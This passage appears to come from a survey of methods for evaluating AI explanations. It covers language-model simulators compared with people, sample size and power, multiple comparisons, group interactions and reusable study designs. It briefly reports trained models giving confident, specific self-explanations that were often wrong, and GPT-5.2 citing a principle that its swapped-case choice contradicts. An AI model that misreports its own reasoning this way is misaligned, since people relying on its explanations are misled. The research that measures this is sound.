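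Karvonen and colleagues had AI simulators predict from a conversation whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Five simulators of very different strength did no better when also given the model's own explanation. The researchers then trained the models being explained to give explanations based on thousands of investigations of such edits. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers attributed the drop to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator already predicts well from the conversation alone, so relying on these claims is more likely to make its predictions worse.

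| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | A choice between two answers about a short, structured case | Something unexpected it did in an open-ended response |
| What changes | Usually one or two listed facts | Any part of the prompt |
| What the simulator predicts | The model's answer to the new case | Whether the edit changes the behaviour |
| Effect of untrained explanations | Gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points | No gain |

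The results are compatible because the tasks differ so much. The choice of model does not explain the difference in results, since both studies included Qwen3-8B, whose explanations added 8.1 points in the first study (Mayne and colleagues) and nothing in the second (Karvonen and colleagues). The second study switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, but models without such reasoning also produced gains in the first. The strength of the simulators does not explain the difference either. Stronger simulators gained less in the first study, at about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones, but even weak simulators gained nothing from untrained explanations in the second.

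A more likely reason is that a structured case lists nearly everything the model could have used, so the explanation only has to pick out the facts that mattered. To explain its error, the model that misread the code would have had to identify the two names that misled it, and a model that did so would probably not have made the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also made their test hard by selecting behaviour that was unexpected, so their results don't show that self-explanations are useless for ordinary open-ended answers.

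Even on structured cases, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five simulators to the wrong prediction, which the average doesn't show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

The best form of explanation also depends on the task. Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how smaller models would answer questions about a Wikipedia passage. Reasoning that a model wrote before answering an earlier question improved its predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards improved them by only about 3 to 4.5. Much of that reasoning was about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and still improved predictions of other models by 18.2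 on average. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen models, whose short explanations to the user helped more than their much longer reasoning.

### How simulators compare with people

None of these gains shows that people would benefit. ConSim relies on a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, which it says found high correlations between language models' results and people's. But ConSim acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank its explanation methods in the same order as language models do.

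Less encouragingly, people's and language models' predictions agreed only about 60% of the time in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. The questions had yes/no answers, so random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. If chance agreement was about 50%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.2.

Both findings can be true, because people and simulators may do well on the same easy tasks and badly on the same hard ones, which produces a high correlation, and still disagree about many individual items. Neither figure shows whether an explanation that helps simulators also helps people. Mayne and colleagues' simulators improved partly because explanations kept them from predicting too many changes. Hong and Roth's volunteers often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, so explanations may have less of this bias to correct in people.

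Different automated tests do not always give the same results either. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the answers of the models they were studying, with and without explanations in the training material, and measured which explanations helped. For step-by-step reasoning, the results were broadly in line with GPT-5-mini's. For several kinds of attribution, the two tests gave different or even opposite rankings, so they cannot both be good substitutes for people. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely simulators' predictions match human thinking.

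### What would justify the substitution

Suppose the company wants to use a simulator to choose among eight explanation methods for its managers. It should first give the managers and the simulator the same test, with and without the same explanations, and compare how much the explanations raise their scores. Comparing average accuracy is not enough because it can hide different gains. If managers score 60% with or without an explanation, while the simulator rises from 56% without one to 64% with one, both average 60%, but only the simulator improved.

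The best standard for the simulator is how well one group of managers predicts another. The company could split its managers randomly into two halves, calculate each method's gain in each half, and correlate the two sets of gains. If that correlation is 0.7, and the simulator's gains correlate with those of each half at about 0.65, the simulator is almost as informative as a second group of managers. If the simulator's correlation is only 0.2, it cannot replace them. Eight methods give only a rough estimate of a correlation, so the company should repeat the comparison on several tasks.

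How closely a simulator needs to match people depends on the decision. Suppose three explanation methods raise managers' scores by 2, 5 and 8 points and the simulator's by 6, 9 and 12. The simulator identifies the best method, but it overstates each gain by 4 points, which would mislead a company deciding whether the weakest method is worth using. The comparison should also include an empty explanation and one that leaks the answer, to check that the simulator responds to bad explanations as managers do.

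Such a check is expensive, since eight methods and a control group with 50 managers each require 450 people. It makes sense only if researchers will use the simulator for many similar tests afterwards. They would have to repeat at least part of the check for a different task, group of people or simulator.

The usual automated test also leaves out some of what a human study measures. The simulator can see all twenty examples while it answers, but people at work usually can't, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants predicted less well once the decision tree was out of sight. A simulator's score also doesn't measure whether a busy manager will look at the explanation, or how well she will feel she understands it.

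Other uses need much less agreement between simulators and people. Before a human study, researchers can give the items to several simulators without explanations and replace any that all the simulators predict correctly, because people may also find them too easy. If the simulators misjudge how hard some items are for people, the study loses a little efficiency, but the participants' own baseline will still show how hard the final test was. Simulators don't need to resemble people to find leaks, because if even one can work out the hidden classes from an explanation, the explanation leaks them.

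Researchers can also use simulators to shortlist methods for a human study, as long as they also include one or two low-ranked methods in case the ranking is wrong. For example, Karvonen and colleagues gave the model Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate a language model's internal activity into descriptions. None of the tools helped it predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. This result is a reason to improve the tools before paying participants, though the tools might have helped people who predict less well unaided.

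Finally, a simulator can measure how much information an explanation contains, as Mayne and colleagues use theirs to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally-grounded evaluation, because no people take part. If the explanation improves the simulator's predictions, it contains something a reader could use to predict the model, but a test with the company's managers would be needed to show whether they would find it and use it.

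## Comparing explanation methods across groups of people

Suppose the hiring company has given a prediction test to some of its applicants and developers. Half of each group first studied bar charts of feature attributions, and the other half studied if-then rules. People who studied the rules scored four points higher on average. The company can't yet conclude that rules give more understanding, because the difference may be due to chance. Rules may also have helped one group and not the other, in which case the company should give applicants and developers different explanations. Checking whether the effect differs between groups takes much more data than checking whether the average difference is due to chance.

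### How many answers a comparison needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a certain size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They count a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If people get a share p1 of the answers right in one condition and p2 in the other, a researcher needs this many answers:

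answers per condition = 7.85 × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) ÷ (p2 − p1)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 reflects the 5% threshold and 0.84 the power of 80%.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, volunteers correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations. Detecting a two-point gain over that baseline, about what the study found, would take roughly 9,200 answers in each condition, while detecting a ten-point gain would take about 350. With 700 answers per condition, a researcher could expect to detect only gains of about seven points or more.

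The formula treats all answers as independent, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. A manager who has worked out the network's main rule will get most questions right, and one who hasn't will get many of them wrong. To allow for this, the researcher multiplies the number of answers by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. Suppose half of the participants predict 85% of outputs correctly and the other half 53%, which is roughly the pattern Baer and colleagues found with perfect heatmaps. Then ρ is about 0.12. If each person answers 20 questions, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.12, or about 3.3, and the number of answers needed in each condition rises from 350 to about 1,150. Each condition therefore needs 58 people, rather than the 18 a researcher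 would recruit without this correction.

Longer tests help only a little. With 40 questions instead of 20, the researcher would still need 50 people per condition, and no number of questions would bring that below 42. Recruiting more people is nearly always better than asking the same people more questions.

### Making many comparisons

A researcher who compares many methods will sometimes find a difference by luck. Hase and Bansal reported ten gains by type of data and ten by type of test, and one gain in each set was statistically significant. The p-value (the chance of a gain or loss at least this large if the explanations made no difference) was 0.014 for LIME on tabular data and 0.032 for prototypes in counterfactual tests.

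If no explanation had any effect and the ten comparisons in a set were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the two p-values to 0.14 and 0.32, so neither is still below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With ten p-values, a researcher sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. The two smallest p-values are 0.014 and 0.234 in Hase and Bansal's first set, and 0.032 and 0.122 in their second. No p-value in either set meets its threshold, so the less strict procedure leads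 to the same conclusion.

LIME may still be useful on tabular data. The experiment's best estimate of the gain is still 11.25 points, though this is probably too high because, with margins of error of about nine points, only estimated gains of about nine or more could be significant. If the true gain was five points, every significant estimate would exaggerate it. A new study could settle the question by naming this one comparison in advance, and would then need no correction. Detecting a ten-point gain would take 350 independent answers, compared with about 590 if the study tested all ten comparisons again with the Bonferroni correction.

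There is a further problem with using these results to rank the methods. LIME's gain on tabular data was significant and the gain from Anchors (5.01 points) was not, but it does not follow that LIME was better than Anchors. To find out, one has to test the difference between the two gains, which has a wider margin of error than either:

margin of the difference = √(8.83² + 8.58²) = 12.3

The difference is therefore 6.2 ± 12.3 points. Even over the composite method, which had the smallest gain on tabular data, LIME's advantage was 10.9 ± 13.6 points. These margins are approximate because all students saw the same test items, so the gains are not completely independent. But the experiment gives no firm evidence that LIME beat any other method.

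### Whether the better method depends on the group

An average over everyone can hide opposite effects. Suppose the company's results look like this:

| | Right answers with charts | Right answers with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60% | 70% |
| Developers | 80% | 75% |

With equal numbers of applicants and developers, charts average 70% and rules 72.5%, so the two methods look almost equally good. In fact, applicants did better with rules and developers with charts. To test whether the difference between the methods depends on the group, a researcher can fit this regression to the individual answers:

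log-odds of a right answer = b0 + b1 × rules + b2 × developer + b3 × rules × developer + person + item

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). "Rules" is 1 for people who studied rules and 0 for people who studied charts, and "developer" is 1 for developers and 0 for applicants. So b1 is the advantage of rules over charts for applicants, which is about 0.44 in this example if we leave out the last two terms. The interaction, b3, is how much that advantage changes for developers. Here it is about −0.73, so rules have a disadvantage of 0.29 for developers.

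The last two terms are random effects. Each person gets an adjustment for being generally good or bad at the test, and each question gets one for being easy or hard. Like the design effect, the person term accounts for the similarity among answers from the same person. The item term accounts for the questions being a sample too, since another 32 application forms might have produced different scores. Hase and Bansal instead repeatedly redrew both students and test items at random from their data and recalculated each gain to see how much it varied.

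A method can also help with some questions and not others. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three explanation methods by having people decide which mushrooms to pick with the help of an image classifier. Showing the most similar known examples improved decisions the most overall, but the effects differed from one mushroom to another. When this happens, the researcher should also let the method's effect vary between questions in her analysis. Otherwise she may be too sure of a result that depends on a few questions.

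Interactions take a lot of data to detect because they combine the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. Detecting a ten-point difference between charts and rules takes about 700 independent answers in total. Detecting that this difference is ten points larger for applicants than for developers takes about 700 in each of the four cells, or 2,800 in total. If it is only five points larger, the total is about 11,000.

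A clear interaction is enough to decide which explanation to give each group, but it doesn't show that technical knowledge made the groups respond differently. The company can randomly assign people to charts or rules, but it can't randomly make someone a developer. Its developers may also be younger than its applicants or more used to taking tests, and either could account for the result.

### When a question is harder for one group

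Suppose a test question asks what the network does with a null value in the date field. An applicant may know that the network treats an empty date as a long employment gap and still get the question wrong because she doesn't know what "null" means.

Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty, describes this with a formula:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

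Here θ (theta) is the person's understanding of the system, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The slope a is how sharply the question separates people who understand more from those who understand less. Suppose a developer and an applicant both have a θ of 0, and a question has a slope of 1. If its difficulty is 0 for developers, the developer has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the word "null" raises its difficulty to 1 for applicants, the applicant's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27%. A test made up of such questions would show a gap of 23 percentage points between two groups with equal understanding.

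A test has measurement invariance if people with equal understanding have equal expected scores regardless of group. To check the question about null values, for example, researchers can compare applicants and developers who have the same total on all the other questions. If the applicants still do worse on it, something other than understanding is probably making it harder for them. Lincroft and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their test of PatchLens, where every answer option relied on a word taught only in the other tool.

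A question's slope can also differ between groups. It might be 2 for developers and 0.2 for applicants, perhaps because applicants read the question in several ways. Developers one unit above the question's difficulty would then get it right 88% of the time, and developers one unit below would get it right 12% of the time. For applicants, the figures would be 55% and 45%, so the question would hardly measure anything in that group.

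These checks can't detect a problem that makes every question harder for applicants by the same amount. No single question stands out, and the results look the same as if applicants understood less. Statistics alone can't solve this, so a researcher needs at least a few questions that she has good reason to think are equally hard for both groups. One way to find them is to have people from each group explain aloud what they think a question means.

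How much a violation matters depends on the comparison. If "null" is equally confusing after charts and after rules, the company can still compare the two methods among applicants, but it can't conclude from the scores that developers understand the network better than applicants do. Comparing gains between groups can also mislead. Suppose an explanation raises everyone's θ from 1 to 2. On the same question, developers improve from 73% to 88% and applicants from 50% to 73%. The explanation seems to have helped applicants more, although both groups' understanding increased by the same amount.

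Ratings need the same check. A developer who knows how much there is to know about a neural network may rate her own understanding 3 out of 5, while an applicant with a much vaguer idea of how it works may rate his 4.

### Groups that start near the top

Suppose an explanation raises applicants' average score from 60% to 70% and developers' from 90% to 95%.

| | Raw gain | Share of the possible gain | Increase in log-odds |
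|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 points | 10 of 40 points, or 25% | 0.44 |
| Developers | 5 points | 5 of 10 points, or 50% | 0.75 |

The explanation helped applicants twice as much as developers by the raw gain, but it helped developers more by the other two measures. The regression in the previous example uses log-odds, so it would show an interaction in favour of developers. Only an interaction in which the better method differs between groups, as with the charts and rules, stays the same under every measure.

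The raw gain is the right measure when every additional correct answer is worth the same. If each correct prediction prevents one bad decision, and both groups handle 100 cases a month, the explanation prevents ten bad decisions a month in the applicants' cases and five in the developers'. A company that can explain the network to only one group should use this figure.

The share of the possible gain, which Mayne and colleagues report as normalised gain, is a better measure of how much an explanation taught people of what they did not already know. It also makes studies with different baselines easier to compare. But it becomes unstable near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% counts as half of the possible gain. It also exaggerates losses there, since a fall from 90% to 85% counts as −50% and a fall from 60% to 55% as only −12.5%. And it assumes that perfect scores are possible,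 although even people who fully understand a system make careless mistakes.

When a requirement sets a passing score, neither measure answers the company's question. It should count how many people in each group pass.

No calculation can remove a ceiling effect like the one in Eidt and Feldhus's test, where even novices got nearly everything right. If developers score 95% with either method, the researcher needs harder questions. She can check whether new questions are hard enough by piloting them with a few people from the most knowledgeable group.

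Explanations can produce a small gain even when scores start well below the maximum. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used two language models as judges in addition to its human volunteers. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The paper attributes the difference to the stronger judge having less room to improve, but that judge's highest score without explanations on any type of question was 62.7%, about 37 points below the maximum. The judges could also decline to answer, so part of each gain may come from guessing more often.

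### Studies with more than one group

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested people's understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers, and checked whether the results depended on their backgrounds. They recruited 202 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and left out three who failed an attention check. The participants studied an algorithm that sorted applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

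The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five displays. One only listed the attributes the algorithm considered. The other four differed in whether they showed how the attributes added up to a decision and whether they let people change an applicant's attributes. The test had 12 questions. Three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as that good grades help.

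| Display | Average right answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples, workings shown | 6.0 |
| Changeable examples, workings hidden | 6.9 |
| Changeable examples, workings shown | 7.5 |

Being able to change the examples clearly helped people, though they also spent about five minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues estimated that it added 2.06 right answers, and that seeing the workings added 1.09. Both estimates are probably too high, because the published coefficients make sense only if the researchers counted people who saw just the list among those who saw fixed examples with hidden workings. The averages in the table give gains of about 1.6 and 0.7.

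Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effects of the displays did not depend on education or technical literacy, because none of the interactions was significant. But the estimated benefit of changeable examples was 0.9 right answers smaller for people with a bachelor's degree, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.3. Changeable examples may therefore have helped both groups equally, or helped graduates little and everyone else a great deal. With about 40 people per display, the study had little chance of distinguishing between these possibilities.

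The same regression shows why ratings are a poor basis for comparing groups, since a researcher relying on them would have picked the wrong group as the one that understood the algorithm better. Among people who had neither changeable examples nor visible workings, those with a degree got about 1.1 more questions right but did not rate their understanding higher. Those with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did not get more questions right.

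In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) relied on such perceptions but compared two groups with very different knowledge of AI. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) had proposed comparisons of this kind, for example between engineers and riders of self-driving cars. Ehsan and colleagues recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 Mechanical Turk workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education level.

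Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their explanations. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. Another announced each move without giving a reason. The third displayed the unlabeled numbers its algorithm used to choose between moves. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed.

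Students and crowd workers did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, which came first overall. The odds of a higher rank were about twice as high among crowd workers as among students for the robot that announced its moves, and about twice as high among students as among crowd workers for the robot that displayed numbers. Students also judged the robot that displayed numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves.

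Ehsan and colleagues describe this as unwarranted faith in numbers, since nobody had told the participants what the numbers meant or which move each one belonged to. Some students may have recognised the numbers, because they had recently sat exams on this type of algorithm. Asking participants, for example, which number belonged to the robot's next move would have shown who understood the display. Rankings also can't show whether a whole group found the explanations clear, because someone who understood none of the three robots still had to rank one first.

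Researchers can also keep the type of participant the same and change the task. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predict which kind of tree was most common in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about the first subject. Each person in the main study saw one of four kinds of explanation, or none, and made 32 predictions, each one first alone and then again after seeing a model's answer.

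*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that the explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. On the forest task, many of them did not improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it was uncertain, or help them trust it to the right degree. On the reoffending task, showing how much each input had contributed to the output achieved more of these aims than the other methods did. Counterfactual explanations, which supposedly resemble the way people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree even on the reoffending task.

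Knowledge of the subject could plausibly explain the difference in results between the tasks, but the tasks also differed in their inputs and models. People may also feel they know something about crime without actually knowing it. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give both tasks to foresters and to probation officers.

### Crowd workers in place of professionals

According to *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), almost all earlier studies of explanations for language-processing systems tested only lay people. Crowd workers are cheap and available in large numbers, which matters given the sample sizes above, but whether they are suitable depends on which people they stand in for.

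Crowd workers can be reasonable substitutes for applicants. Cheng and colleagues chose university admissions partly because about half of Mechanical Turk workers had a bachelor's degree, according to a survey they cite, and so had some experience of applying to a university. Most crowd workers have probably applied for a job too, though they have less to lose in a study than a real applicant. They are much weaker substitutes for hiring managers, who bring years of experience to each form and may see at once that an explanation omits something important.

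An explanation might help crowd workers more than professionals because it teaches them things professionals already know, so the benefit disappears in real use. Or it might help only people who know enough about the field to interpret it, so a study with crowd workers misses the benefit. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility* recommends testing experts under time limits, because experts with unlimited time may decide so well on their own that an AI system can't improve their decisions. Time limits are also closer to how many experts work.

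*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), an article on the website AIhub, describes a study of explanations for matching scientific papers to reviewers. The study began with substitute participants and a simplified task. Most of those who saw highlighted passages found them helpful, and the explanations made people more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse than without explanations. That is a good reason not to give the same highlights to the people who actually match papers to reviewers, although the highlights might not harm them, because they know the research field and might ignore a misleading passage.

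A company can check its human substitutes much as it would check an AI simulator, by giving them and a few professionals the same test and estimating how much the difference between the methods' results depends on the group. If the company only wants to choose the better method, the same method just needs to produce better results in both groups.

Since managers are scarce, each should try both methods in random order, with different application forms for each method. Suppose 20 managers answer 32 questions each, about 60% of the answers are right, and ρ is 0.1. If ten managers use charts and the other ten use rules, the margin of error for the difference between the methods is about 15 points. If all 20 use charts for half of the questions and rules for the other half, differences between managers cancel out and the margin falls to about seven points. This works only if learning from the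 first method doesn't affect answers with the second, and the margin will be wider if some managers benefit more from one method than others do.

### Designs that researchers can reuse

Researchers rarely repeat each other's experiments, so a difference between two studies may come from their participants, their questions or their explanations. In spring 2025, participants in a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, drafted experiments that others could adapt, to make repetition easier. The report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, outlines three of them and recommends measuring both perceived and actual understanding. It also recommends analysing each question separately, not only the total score, because questions differ in difficulty and people do well on different ones. That would help researchers find questions that are unfair to one group,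 but it would also multiply the number of comparisons.

In the first design, medical experts help improve a model that sorts images of tumours into five types. They look at 20 images with the model's answers and correct its mistakes, some of them with explanations and some without. The researchers retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it improves. They also measure how often the experts accept right answers and correct wrong ones.

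The seminar suggests that the model should be wrong about only three of the 20 images, because experts who see many mistakes may stop trusting it. But with 30 experts in each condition, the researchers would have only 90 chances per condition to see whether someone catches a mistake. The margin of error for a difference between two conditions would be about 15 percentage points, even before accounting for the fact that answers from the same person are related. The researchers would need more experts or more images.

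The second design examines whether people can assess the fairness of a hiring system. It covers four groups: applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs such as trade unions, and job centre staff. Stumpf and colleagues suggest different information for each group. For example, they expect counterfactual explanations to be most useful to applicants, and feature attributions to managers and watchdogs. Each participant would see one of six interfaces, which combine three types of explanation with two versions of another feature, and then fill in a questionnaire from the point of view of their role. The researchers think online participants could play applicants, but that hiring managers would be harder to imitate.

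Testing six interfaces with four groups gives 24 combinations, which takes 1,200 people at 50 per combination. There are 15 possible comparisons between interfaces within each group, or 60 in total, so the Bonferroni significance threshold is 0.0008. A company would do better to pick two interfaces and two groups and decide in advance which comparison matters most. It would also have to write its own test of understanding. The seminar lists actual understanding among the things to measure, but in the task it describes, people judge how well the system does its job, and that judgement has no right answer. The company could add a task that has one, such as having the watchdogs identify which of several versions of the system penalise parental leave.

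In the third design, nurses decide which of ten patients should get the one free bed in intensive care. Each nurse first chooses alone, then chooses again after seeing an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees counterfactual explanations, and a third sees feature attributions that compare one patient with another. The system's recommendation is right in 80% of cases. The researchers report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, which shows whether an explanation helps nurses notice mistakes or merely makes them agree with the system more often.

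Nurses then take an optional test of understanding, in which they predict how the system would rank new patients. The two groups that get explanations would still see them during this test, which would reveal answers. A counterfactual explanation in this design describes what would have to change for the system to rate patient B as more urgent than patient A, so nurses can infer that the system currently ranks A first. Researchers who reuse the design should leave explanations out of the test so that all three groups must rely on what they have learned.
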